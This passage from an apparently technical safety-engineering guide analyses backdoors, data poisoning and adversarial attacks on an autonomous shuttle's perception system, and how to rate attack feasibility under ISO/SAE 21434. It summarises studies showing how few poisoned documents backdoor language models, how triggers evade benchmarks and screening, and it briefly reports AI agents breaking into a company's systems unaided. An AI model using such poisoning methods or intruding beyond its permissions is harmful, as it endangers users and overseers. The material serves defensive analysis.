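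## Analysing poisoned training data and backdoors

The shuttle team can test a printed pattern by filming the jacket and counting the frames in which the pattern works. A backdoor is harder to analyse because the team doesn't know what signal to look for. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, describes object detectors that perform normally until a hidden trigger makes an object disappear from their results. The shuttle's detector could miss a pedestrian this way.

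### A systematic fault that passes the tests

A safety engineer would class the yellow-bag backdoor as a systematic fault. It entered during development, every shuttle with that model has it, and it recurs whenever someone carries the bag. Replacing a shuttle's computer or adding a spare doesn't help if the new computer runs the same model. Engineers try to prevent systematic faults through disciplined development and to find the rest through reviews and tests, with stricter requirements at higher ASILs. They don't normally give these faults a failure rate.

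A backdoor can be harder to find by testing than an ordinary defect. Suppose an ordinary defect makes the network miss people with umbrellas, and 1 pedestrian in 1,000 carries one. A test with 100,000 pedestrians would include about 100 umbrellas, so engineers would have a good chance of noticing the pattern. But an attacker can choose a signal that the test doesn't contain. If no test image shows the yellow bag, doubling the number of images won't reveal the backdoor unless the new ones show it. The shuttle maker bought some of its test images from the same supplier as its training images, which made it easier for the attacker to keep the bag out of the test.

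The team should still record a suspected backdoor as a systematic fault, even if it hasn't proved malice, because the safety process will then require it to find out where the backdoor entered and which vehicles have it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes "natural" trojans, which arise when a model learns a false shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. Someone who discovers the shortcut can exploit it like a planted backdoor.

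### How little poison is enough

Researchers often describe poisoning attacks by the percentage of training data that the attacker controls, which suggests that larger datasets are safer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Most of these documents contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the phrase.

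At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work, but 100 were not. For the largest models, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success.

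The researchers did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that commercial models go through. The shuttle maker also can't use the figure of 250 to work out how many images would poison a pedestrian detector. But it can't assume that buying more images will reduce the threat.

Poisoning can also change a model's behaviour without any trigger. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by the US health agency AHRQ, describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset for language models. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing one million of 100 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) with vaccine misinformation took 2,000 articles and increased harmful content by 4.8%. Popular open-source benchmarks did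 not detect the poisoned models, according to NYU Langone, the New York medical centre behind the work. The team is developing a check against a structured collection of medical knowledge instead.

Clean data can even make poisoning worse. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a small network that reads handwritten digits. The poisoned images showed the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. The other images showed 5, 6, 8 and 9, correctly labelled and without that patch. The researchers then added the patch to new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 to see whether the network would read them as 7:

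| Training images | Patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s read as 7 |
|---|---:|
| 500 poisoned digits, no extra clean digits | 9.8% |
| The same, plus 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 | 60.5% |
| The same, plus 9,000 clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 | 6.2% |

They found a similar effect in a language model. They instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the second model answered in German 72% of the time if a question mentioned Michael.

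Clarke and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples alone leave it unclear whether the odd behaviour belongs to the task or to the trigger. Clean examples of the same task settle the matter, because they show the task without the behaviour. In their simplified model, the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)).

n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c are how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, but adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. The formula does not explain why very large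 amounts of poisoned data sometimes work without clean data.

These results complicate official advice. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies in four countries, recommends adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which clean data did weaken poisoning, so the advice may sometimes work, but the shuttle team shouldn't rely on it. The team also shouldn't assume a supplier's images are safe because a trial network trained only on them shows no backdoor, since the same images could create one once the maker mixes them with others.

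Screening examples one by one has limits too. In the German experiment, Clarke and colleagues kept a response only if it was a list of whole numbers, so the poisoned data contained no German words for a screen to find.

### From data purchase to update

The team can trace the camera network's development to find where poison could enter. For "no braking", this invented analysis again assumes that the lidar also misses.

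| Stage | Threat | Resulting hazard | Control | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data purchase | Someone plants doctored images in the supplier's collection | No braking for people carrying a chosen object | Trace images to their origin, check for changes on delivery and inspect a sample | Origin and fingerprint of each image, inspection results |
| Labelling | A labeller deletes the outlines around some pedestrians, or outlines shadows as people | No braking for similar pedestrians, or hard braking at shadows | Have a second firm label a sample independently | Who labelled each image, and how the maker settled disagreements |
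| Pretrained model | The publisher, or an intruder on its server, plants a backdoor | No braking when the planted signal appears | Use a known publisher, verify the file and ask about its training data | Exact version, signature, publisher's statement |
| Fine-tuning | An employee adds images or changes the training code | No braking for people the employee chose | Limit access and require a second person's approval | Signed list of the data, code and settings for each run |
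| Updates | Someone corrupts the new data, or swaps the model before signing | No braking across the whole fleet | Repeat the data checks and tests, then release to a few shuttles first | Data and tests behind each release, and which shuttles have it |

Poisoning a dataset at the purchase stage can be cheap. Some large image collections are lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can replace the images stored there. According to the NSA, buying enough domains to poison such a dataset often costs about $1,000, and in some cases only $60. A cryptographic hash, a fingerprint computed from the file, will reveal the replacement if the supplier recorded the original image's hash, but it won't reveal doctoring that happened before the supplier computed the hash.

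Labels need a separate check because an attacker can change them without altering the rest of the dataset. *MOBA* (2025) describes a lidar attack in which the attacker also removes the target object's label, so the detector learns that nothing is there.

A pretrained model can carry a backdoor into the shuttle even if the maker's own training images are clean. A model's ordinary performance is a poor guide to whether someone has tampered with it. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers planted false medical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the model still performed well on other biomedical tasks. Similarly, *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that models fine-tuned on poisoned medical data scored close to clean ones on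 standard benchmarks.

Updates can also pass a fault from one network to the next. If the maker uses the current network to label new images from the road, any people it misses get no outline, so the next network may learn to miss them too. The NSA advises developers to repeat verification and validation whenever new data or user feedback enters a model. Here, that means having people or a separately trained network check the labels.

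### What a random inspection can find

Suppose the maker buys a million images, of which 250 are poisoned, and an inspector checks 1,000 at random. If the inspector would recognise any poisoned image, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − 250/1,000,000)^1,000 ≈ 22%.

An inspector would need to check about 12,000 images for a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned image. At ten seconds each, that takes about 33 hours, which is reasonable for a component that could kill someone. But the inspector would find only about three of the 250 poisoned images on average, and removing those three would leave the attack almost intact. If the inspector finds even one, the maker should therefore not use any of the purchased images until it knows where that one came from.

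Knowing where to look greatly reduces the number of images to check. If all 250 came from one contributor of 50,000 images, checking about 600 of that contributor's images would give the same 95% chance. The maker might start there if the contributor were new or had recently reported a break-in. Without such a clue, the maker would have to check 600 images from each of 20 equal contributors, or 12,000 again.

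The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that the inspector would recognise a poisoned image. If the inspector recognised only one in ten, a 95% chance of finding one would require checking about 120,000 images. Some attacks leave very little for an inspector to notice. *Mirage* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a lidar detector mistake pedestrians for cars, although every label in the poisoned training data is correct, so comparing labels with objects would find nothing wrong. The trigger can also look ordinary. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), a cone by the road, which an inspector would have no reason to question, made a poisoned system misread lanes in real driving scenes.

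### What testing cannot rule out

Specialists can also examine the finished model for backdoors. TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence agencies' research body, IARPA, concentrated on two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters, and is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor, and takes much more computing.

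Detectors' results depend on the backdoor. In one set of tests on language models, four detectors had perfect scores against backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues then tried the detectors on less reliable backdoors, and the worst result was about as good as guessing. In earlier tests on question-answering models, most detectors were only slightly less accurate on less reliable backdoors than on more reliable ones. An unreliable backdoor could still be useful to someone attacking the shuttles, because a fleet gives the attacker many chances for it to work.

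A clean scan is therefore useful evidence, but it cannot rule out a backdoor in a network. Reese and colleagues also warn that defenders can't be certain they have removed a backdoor completely, which matters when the maker retrains a model after finding one. They report that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers in real attacks, and that scans of public model collections found no coordinated campaign. This is some evidence that such attacks are rare, although the scans could have missed the kinds of backdoor that defeated the detectors.

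*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can add a backdoor that nobody can find by trying inputs. For certain training methods, even someone with the complete model and its training data cannot detect the backdoor. The proof assumes that the attacker trains the model, so it applies more directly to a downloaded model than to bought training images.

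### Which controls carry weight

Provenance records limit the damage from poisoning, though they don't prevent it. The NSA recommends recording changes to the data in a signed log that people can add to but not alter. If the image supplier reports a break-in, the shuttle maker can use the log to find the affected images, the models trained on them and the shuttles running those models, instead of having to suspect every model.

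A valid signature on a dataset shows who approved the images and that nobody has changed them since, but not that they were clean when they were signed. The NSA also suggests asking suppliers to certify that their data contain no known compromised material, but a supplier unaware of any problem with the yellow-bag images could honestly certify them.

A second model can protect people even if nobody has discovered the backdoor, provided its origins are independent of the first model's. Two camera networks could learn the same signal if they were trained on the same bought images or built on the same pretrained model. Combining sensors in one network is not enough either. *MOBA* extends its attack to networks that combine camera and lidar data, and these networks learn to follow the poisoned lidar data even when the camera images are clean. The shuttle's separate lidar check avoids this problem.

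The second channel can also help the maker discover a backdoor. On dry days, the lidar would stop the shuttle for people with yellow bags while the camera network classified the road as empty. If engineers review these disagreements, they might connect them to the bags before the first day of heavy spray. The review would not reveal a signal that the attacker saves for a single use.

A runtime limit works even if nobody knows the signal. Slowing from 5 to 1.5 metres per second in heavy spray cuts the shuttle's kinetic energy by 91% and gives a pedestrian more time to get out of the way. The limit must be in ordinary code that the camera network cannot override, and it must use a measurement of spray that doesn't come from that network.

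With these protections, the maker can try to show that the shuttle is acceptably safe even if its camera network has a backdoor. This is easier to support than a claim that the network has no backdoor. On a test track, the team could switch off the camera's pedestrian detections and drive the shuttle towards dummies in each kind of weather. Wherever the lidar alone fails to stop the shuttle reliably, the maker should lower the speed limit or keep the shuttle out of service.

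## Rating how feasible an attack is

The shuttle team now has attack paths that involve printed jackets, doctored images and stolen signing keys, and it cannot deal with all of them at once. A TARA ranks them by combining a rating of how bad the result would be with a rating of how easily someone could carry out the attack. ISO/SAE 21434 lets each company choose how to rate feasibility, but an annex gives three example methods. The most detailed, the attack-potential method, scores the effort an attacker needs. The car industry borrowed it from the evaluation of secure IT products.

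### Scoring the effort

Analysts score five factors and add up the points. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, list the standard's example values:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
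| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

A low total means the attack takes little effort, so it is highly feasible. Totals of 0–13 count as high feasibility, 14–19 as medium, 20–24 as low, and 25 or more as very low.

Elapsed time includes the time needed to find the weakness and to build and use the attack. Its points rise unevenly. For example, an attack that takes five weeks scores 13 points more than one that takes four, and that difference is almost as wide as the entire "high" band.

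*Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) gives the same values and bands. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) gives only 10 points for up to six months in its account of EVITA, an older method for rating attacks on cars. The difference can change a rating. If a proficient attacker needs five months, public information, easy access and standard equipment, the total is 21 (low) with the standard's example value of 17, but 14 (medium) with 10. A team that cites ISO/SAE 21434 should use 17 and record which table it used.

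### Inventing a pattern and copying one

In this example, which uses made-up scores, the shuttle team rates how feasible it is for someone to hide from the camera network by wearing a jacket with a printed pattern. The team rates the attack twice, first for an attacker who has to invent the pattern and then for one who prints a published pattern.

| Factor | Inventing the pattern | Copying it |
|---|---|---|
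| Elapsed time | Up to a month: 4 | Less than a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge | Confidential details of the network: 7 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy, because the shuttles use open roads: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised computers and cameras: 4 | A printer: 0 |
| Total | 22 (low feasibility) | 1 (high feasibility) |

Neither rating uses the disputed value for six months. The jacket and the shuttle are the same in both columns, but the total falls by 21 points as soon as someone publishes a working pattern.

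### From feasibility to risk

The team then looks up the risk value, from 1 to 5, in a matrix. This is the standard's example, as *Risk Assessment Graphs* reproduces it:

| Impact | High feasibility | Medium | Low | Very low |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Severe | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Major | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Moderate | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Failing to brake for a pedestrian could kill someone, so the impact is severe. Inventing the pattern therefore has a risk value of 3, and copying it has a value of 5. When several attack paths lead to the same threat, the standard's example rates the threat by the most feasible path, so this threat gets a 5 once a pattern is public.

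The jacket causes harm only if the lidar also misses its wearer, so the rating has to cover the whole attack path. If the attacker waits for heavy spray, one analyst might leave the window of opportunity at "easy" because it often rains, while another might change it to "moderate", which adds 3 points. With those points added, copying would score 4, which still means high feasibility, but inventing would score 25, and its risk value would fall from 3 to 2.

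An attacker could instead send the lidar false signals, but then two steps must succeed. EVITA, as Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe it, gives such a path the rating of its hardest step. *Risk Assessment Graphs* adds the steps' scores. If the false signals scored 12 (high) and the new pattern 22 (low), EVITA's rule would rate the path low, while addition would rate it very low. Addition seems too optimistic here, because one expert could do both steps and the total would count that person's skill twice.

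### What smart-card evaluators do differently

Evaluators of smart cards, such as bank cards, rate the discovery of an attack (identification) separately from its reuse (exploitation). The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), a guide for these evaluators, explains that anyone managing risk needs to distinguish the effort needed to demonstrate an attack from the effort needed to repeat it, for example after someone has published a script online. The EU's certification scheme uses its own edition of the guide, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2025). The general method for IT products combines the two phases, according to GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips.

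Breier and Hou point out that ISO/SAE 21434 does not separate them either. One analyst can score the jacket at 22 and another at 1, and both can say they followed the standard. The shuttle team can fix this by adding a column to its worksheet. Smart-card evaluators add the two totals together, but the team should keep them apart, because adding 1 to 22 would hide how easy the attack is to copy.

Breier and Hou recommend rating an attack on vehicle hardware as if the attacker were repeating a known one, unless evidence shows that each vehicle needs fresh work. Vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, long enough for procedures and extracted secrets to reach other people. They also advise giving points for secrecy only if there is evidence that the attacker needs controlled information and could not recover it from a bought unit. In the jacket example, this would remove the 7 points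 for confidential knowledge if an attacker could buy a retired shuttle and copy its network. Inventing the pattern would then score 15, and its risk value would rise to 4.

### How hard it is to repeat a published attack

Anyone who gives a score of 1 assumes that the published pattern works as soon as someone prints it. Hamon and Junklewitz tested that assumption at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre by trying to reproduce a published method for making patches that cause a network to misread traffic signs (*Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, 2023).

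The paper left out some of the settings, and the researchers reproducing the attack had to fix faults in the published code. Their own version fooled the network in 75% of simulated views, close to the 78% they got from the original code. Success fell to 55% when they changed the set of simulated views. In a further test, the patches worked in 70% of cases without extra disturbance, 23% when the viewing angle changed, and 7% to 18% when several disturbances occurred together. Patches printed on office paper and stuck to a real stop sign in a laboratory were fairly robust to changes in lighting, but a small change in camera angle could decide whether they worked.

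Hamon and Junklewitz concluded that such attacks on real roads would need significant resources and knowledge. They also noted that an attacker might get a similar result by defacing the sign at random. Their study covers one method on one small network, so it doesn't show that every published attack is this fragile.

The difficulties they met would change the shuttle's score less than one might expect. If an expert needed a month to copy the pattern, the total would be 4 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 11, which still rates as high feasibility. The total would reach 18, which rates as medium, only if the copier also needed confidential details of the network. A layman's score of 1 is reasonable only after somebody has published a ready-to-print pattern that works on this shuttle.

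### What AI tools change

Capable AI tools can reduce the scores for time and expertise. The clearest recent evidence is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a human expert directing the attack. An analyst who gives a network intrusion 6 points because it "needs an expert" should now consider whether an AI tool could provide that expertise.

The evidence for physical attacks on perception is less direct. Missing settings and faulty code delayed Hamon and Junklewitz in 2023, and AI coding agents can now fix many such problems. But agents cannot carry out the physical trials needed to test whether a jacket fools a shuttle's perception system in the rain, so those trials still take time.

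Lower scores matter most for attacks that seemed less risky because they looked difficult. If AI tools let a proficient attacker invent the pattern in a week, the total falls from 22 to 16 and the risk value rises from 3 to 4. Copying was already rated high, so its risk value stays at 5. The shuttle maker could test its assumptions by giving an engineer with no background in machine learning a coding agent and a week to attack a copy of the network in a laboratory.

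### Why analysts disagree

Breier and Hou cite criticism from within the car industry by Greiner and colleagues, who found that the attack-potential method gives inconsistent results that often do not match reality. Greiner's group singled out the window of opportunity as a factor that analysts understand very differently. Kamtam and colleagues found that this factor fails to distinguish remote attacks from physical ones, and proposed estimating it by simulation.

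Breier and Hou show that an attack's feasibility rating can vary widely with the attacker. In one example, an electromagnetic pulse disturbs a controller while it checks its software. The attack scores 27 (very low feasibility) for the first person to develop it, 11 (high) for someone repeating it on their own vehicle, 15 (medium) for a workshop employee, and 21 (low) for a stranger who must remove and replace the part unnoticed. If the impact is major, the risk value ranges from 1 to 4 for the same weakness in the same controller. The team should therefore specify the type of attacker before scoring the window of opportunity.

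Choosing one of the standard's other two example methods does not help. One rates an attack only by how close the attacker has to get, and gives every attack that needs physical access a "very low". The other uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used scale for software flaws. It multiplies four numbers and a constant, and Breier and Hou calculate that an attack needing physical access can score at most

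8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.91,

which is below the 1.05 limit for "very low". An unlocked maintenance port on a parked shuttle would therefore have a risk value of at most 2, even if someone could disable the brakes through it in five minutes.

Small changes in what an attacker must know can also greatly change the feasibility rating. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) used a simulated vehicle to compare two attacks with similar physical effects, only one of which required confidential design data. The attack that didn't need this data scored 13 points lower, so its feasibility was rated high instead of low. On the standard's example scale, going from confidential to public knowledge lowers the score by only 7 points, so other factors probably changed too.

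Their comparison shows another gap in the rating, which doesn't account for whether anyone would notice the attack. Their attack received the same maximum risk value as four conventional attacks, even though it set off the vehicle's monitors less than 2.4% of the time and conventional attacks did so 66% to 100% of the time. For the shuttle, the team should record beside each score whether the remote operator would see the attack in time to act.

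*TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Benyahya, Collen and colleagues, 2025) reports that six of the seven steps in a conventional TARA depend on expert opinion. It proposes an objectivity index, which averages four scores from 0 to 1 for the experts' certainty, peer review, use of measuring tools and impartiality. This makes weakly supported ratings visible. But the experts supply the scores themselves, so an overconfident team would get a better index than a careful one. It would probably reveal more to have two analysts rate the same attack separately and explain any difference of more than one band.

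### Effort against a model has no single value

A more basic objection is that one total cannot represent the effort needed to attack a machine-learning model. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, measured a poisoning attack on a network that classified German road signs. They altered half of the training images, and accuracy fell from 94% to 6%. The attack took 21 steps and 1,037 seconds of computing, and it used 9% of a processor and about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory.

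They found no consistent way to convert steps, seconds and computing resources into one unit, so they report each of these measures of effort, and the resulting damage, separately. The attack-potential method avoids this problem by using points set by convention. It counts needing specialised equipment, for example, as exactly as much extra effort as needing a month instead of a day.

The measurements also have limits. The 1,037 seconds cover only the training run, not any time the attacker spent learning the technique. The network had no defences, and few attackers could alter half of a manufacturer's training images. Still, as with FMVEA's attack score, the shuttle team should keep the separate scores as well as their sum.

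### Rating many attacks at once

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) automates most of the assessment for owners who know their system but not the research on attacks. The owner chooses a threat actor, such as a customer or an employee, and answers a questionnaire about the system, how easily that actor could tamper with it, and how serious different failures would be. A language model rewrites the questions to fit the system. The software then compares the answers with the conditions each attack on its list requires, looks up success rates in a dataset of published experiments, and ranks the attacks by risk.

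Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six applications, including an email security system, and report that its results agreed closely with experts' analyses. Using measured success rates improves on judgement alone, but the rates are only as reliable as the experiments that produced them. The drop from 78% to 55% at the Joint Research Centre shows how much the choice of test can matter. FRAME also sorts consequences into privacy, integrity and availability, with no separate category for injuries, so a safety engineer should help fill in the questionnaire, as with SAHARA's criticality scores.

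In *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles*, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues rated published attacks on every stage of a vehicle's camera system, from the scene in front of the lens to the driving software. They give the number of attacks as 35 in the text but list 38 in their table. They rated 13 of these as high risk, 12 as medium and 13 as low. Many of the printed patterns and altered objects rated low because the attacker needed full knowledge of the network. Some attacks with strong light rated high because they needed only standard equipment and little skill. This suggests that the shuttle team should examine attacks using a bright lamp at least as carefully as those using a printed jacket.

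The ratings are useful for comparing attacks, but a company should not copy them into its own TARA. Kühr and colleagues left out elapsed time, the factor that can add the most points, because they thought it would distort the results for attacks on hardware. They also calculate risk by multiplying an impact number by a feasibility number. This gives a severe attack with very low feasibility a risk value of 1, whereas the standard's example matrix gives 2.

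### When to rate again

ISO/SAE 21434 is not explicit about how to update a TARA. Breier and Hou reopen a hardware decision when the architecture or the list of attackers changes, when the system gains a new secret key or security check, or when someone publishes an attack on the same family of components. For a learned component, the team should also reopen the decision when there is a new model or data supplier, or when attackers can get markedly better AI tools.

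Waiting for such events is risky because the team may not hear of them. MITRE updates its attack catalogue every month, so a sensible minimum is to check new entries monthly and fully rescore every attack that could injure someone twice a year. The team should start with totals near the edge of a band. The invented pattern scores 22 and would become medium if it lost 3 points, which is the difference between an expert and a proficient attacker. An attack that scores 40 can wait because it is far from the edge of its band.

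### Why a feasibility rating is not a probability

It is tempting to turn the rating into a number and multiply it by the lidar's miss rate. Suppose an analyst decides that "high" means 0.9. The lidar misses 1 person in 1,000 and the fleet meets 300,000 pedestrians a year, so the calculation gives

300,000 × 0.9 × 1/1,000 = 270 failures to brake a year.

That would be true only if nine out of ten pedestrians wore the jacket. The rating describes how hard the attack is to carry out, not how many people want to do it. Hamon and Junklewitz consider the likelihood of attacks on traffic signs hard to estimate, because there is little evidence about attackers' motives or what they would gain for the resources required.

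The points can't be treated as probabilities either. An attack that scores 22 is not twice as hard as one that scores 11, and nobody has calibrated either score against real attacks. FMVEA's attack score has the same weakness. Medical device makers rate exploitability for similar reasons.

The safety argument should therefore keep the feasibility rating separate from measured probabilities. The rating helps the team decide which attacks to test and treat first. When an attack is highly feasible and the harm is severe, as with a published pattern, the team should assume somebody will try it and test whether the shuttle still stops.

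## Resolving conflicts between safety and security requirements

After the shuttle team decides which attacks to treat, it adds protections, some of which make accidents more likely. For example, a filter that detects printed patterns in the camera's images may also make the shuttle brake for shadows. The team needs to find such conflicts while it can still change the design.

### Four ways the requirements can interact

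In *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS*, a paper on industrial control systems, Li and Hankin (2015) list four relations between safety and security. They credit the list to Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou's *Modeling safety and security interdependencies with BDMP (Boolean logic Driven Markov Processes)* (2010).

| Relation | Meaning | Shuttle example |
|---|---|---|
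| Conditional dependency | Meeting one requirement depends on meeting the other | The shuttle brakes reliably only if nobody can swap its camera model |
| Mutual reinforcement | A measure taken for one also helps the other | The lidar check covers both glare and printed jackets |
| Antagonism | Meeting one makes the other harder to meet | The image filter stops some attacks but causes false braking |
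| Independence | Neither affects the other | Encrypting passengers' payment details has no effect on braking |

One measure can fall under several headings. *Semi-automatic Integrated Safety and Security Analysis for Automotive Systems* (Fockel, Schubert and colleagues) describes a motorway driving system that works out its position from GPS and separately from its sensors, then compares the two. The comparison catches a false position from either source, whether the cause is a fault or tampering, so safety and security reinforce each other. But the software discards the result when the two positions disagree too much. An attacker who falsifies only the GPS signal might therefore fail to mislead the car but still interrupt its automated driving.

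### Conflicts in ordinary engineering

The standard example is a door that should be open in a fire and locked against burglars. Nigam and colleagues write the requirements as two rules: if there is a fire, unlock the door; if a person has not proved their identity, lock it. The rules contradict each other when there is a fire and nobody has proved their identity, so they restrict the second rule to times when there is no fire. This removes the contradiction but makes the lock depend on the fire detector, which the security team must now protect too. Kolb and colleagues mention attackers who set off a fire alarm to release a lock.

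Security work can also disable a safety function by accident. In Li and Hankin's hypothetical pipeline, a pump and a valve must shut off when a sensor shows abnormal pressure. If an attacker jams the connections that normally carry the shutdown commands, a backup action can still shut them off, but a security patch then blocks that backup.

Delay is another common source of conflict. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (Dantas, Nigam and Ruess, 2020) suggests checking whether a countermeasure slows communication enough to break a safety assumption. Suppose the shuttle's brake controller rejects any command older than 50 milliseconds, and commands already take 45 to arrive. Encryption that adds 10 milliseconds would lengthen the stopping distance by only 5 centimetres at 5 metres per second, but the controller would reject every command. Brake commands are not secret, so the team could replace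 the encryption with a faster message authentication code, which still prevents forgery.

Defences for neural networks can add much longer delays. When AdROD ran all its extra detection models continuously, Wu and colleagues measured only 5.4 frames a second on an Nvidia vehicle computer. At that rate, the shuttle would travel about 3.7 metres instead of 2 before its tracker had the four detections it needs.

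### What robust training costs in accuracy

Adversarial training makes a model harder to fool but usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) cites two explanations. Tsipras and colleagues showed that robustness and accuracy inherently conflict for some kinds of data. Ilyas and colleagues attributed the loss of accuracy to features that help a model classify ordinary images but that small alterations can disturb. The shuttle's network might recognise people partly by the fine texture of their clothes. Training it to ignore texture would make it harder to fool, but would also remove a clue that helps it recognise people.

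*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured how much accuracy 186 image classifiers gave up for robustness. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the robust models scored on average 8.5 percentage points lower than ordinary models with the same architecture. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, the average gap was 14 points for the models with an exact match. The most robust ImageNet model classified 78.8% of ordinary images correctly and 62.1% under attack, while the best ordinary model reached 91% without an attack. The newest robust models in the comparison date from 2024, and later ones generally gave up less accuracy than earlier ones.

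More recent methods can reduce the loss of accuracy from adversarial training. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tested two models that recognise a location from a photograph. Ordinary adversarial training never produced a useful model without losing more than 5 points of accuracy. The new method raised the score under attack from zero to 47.3 on one model and 55.3 on the other, while losing less than 5 points of accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training eventually reached higher scores under attack, but lost roughly three times as much accuracy.

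For object detectors, which are closer to what the shuttle uses, the trade-off varies with the images. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) limited how much each layer's output could change in response to a given change in its input, so that small alterations would not grow as they passed through most of the network. The table compares this design and adversarial training with a standard detector. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the attack disturbs where the detector places objects.

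| Images | Detector | Ordinary score | Score under attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Everyday photographs | Standard | 78.7 | 1.7 |
| Everyday photographs | Adversarially trained | 64.1 | 33.3 |
| Driving scenes | Standard | 79.8 | 27.5 |
| Driving scenes | Limited sensitivity | 80.0 | 63.8 |

The attack on the driving scenes was weaker, so the two halves of the table are not comparable. The limited-sensitivity design also lost accuracy on the everyday photographs, scoring 65.1. Still, the driving results suggest that the shuttle maker should test such a design before accepting a loss of accuracy. The design takes about twice as long to train but does not take longer to run. Lébé and colleagues made small digital changes to images, so the maker would have to test printed jackets separately.

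### Explanations and safe stops

Engineers investigating a missed pedestrian want to know which parts of the image influenced the network, but an attacker could use the same information to help copy it. The simplest kind of model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Someone who sees only the scores needs about one query per weight to work out the whole model, while an explanation that lists the weights reveals them all at once. Neural networks are harder to copy, but detailed explanations can still give an attacker more information per query than the answer alone. The shuttle maker can reserve detailed explanations for its engineers and accident investigators, and give the public a plain reason such as "the camera did not detect the person".

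The shuttle's safe stop creates a conflict that restricting access cannot solve. Anyone can trigger the stop by standing in the road or holding up a picture of a person, and a stopped shuttle could block an ambulance. If the maker programmed the shuttle to ignore people who seemed to be obstructing it on purpose, a wrong guess could kill someone. It would be safer to keep the stop and limit the disruption, for example by letting the remote operator reverse the shuttle slowly into a lay-by after checking that the way is clear.

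### Deciding whether to fit a filter

In this example with invented figures, an image filter catches 80% of attacks on the shuttle but causes false braking in 0.5% of encounters with pedestrians. One in 10,000 false brakings injures a passenger. Without the filter, 30% of attacks succeed, and the team counts each successful attack as one injury.

For every million encounters, the filter causes

1,000,000 × 0.005 × 1/10,000 = 0.5 injuries.

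For every attacked encounter, it prevents

0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 injuries.

The filter therefore prevents more injuries than it causes only if attackers target more than 0.5 / 0.24, or about 2.1, encounters per million. For a fleet with 300,000 encounters a year, this threshold is equivalent to one attack every 19 months.

| Attacked encounters per million | Injuries prevented | Injuries caused | Net effect of the filter |
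|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.48 more injuries |
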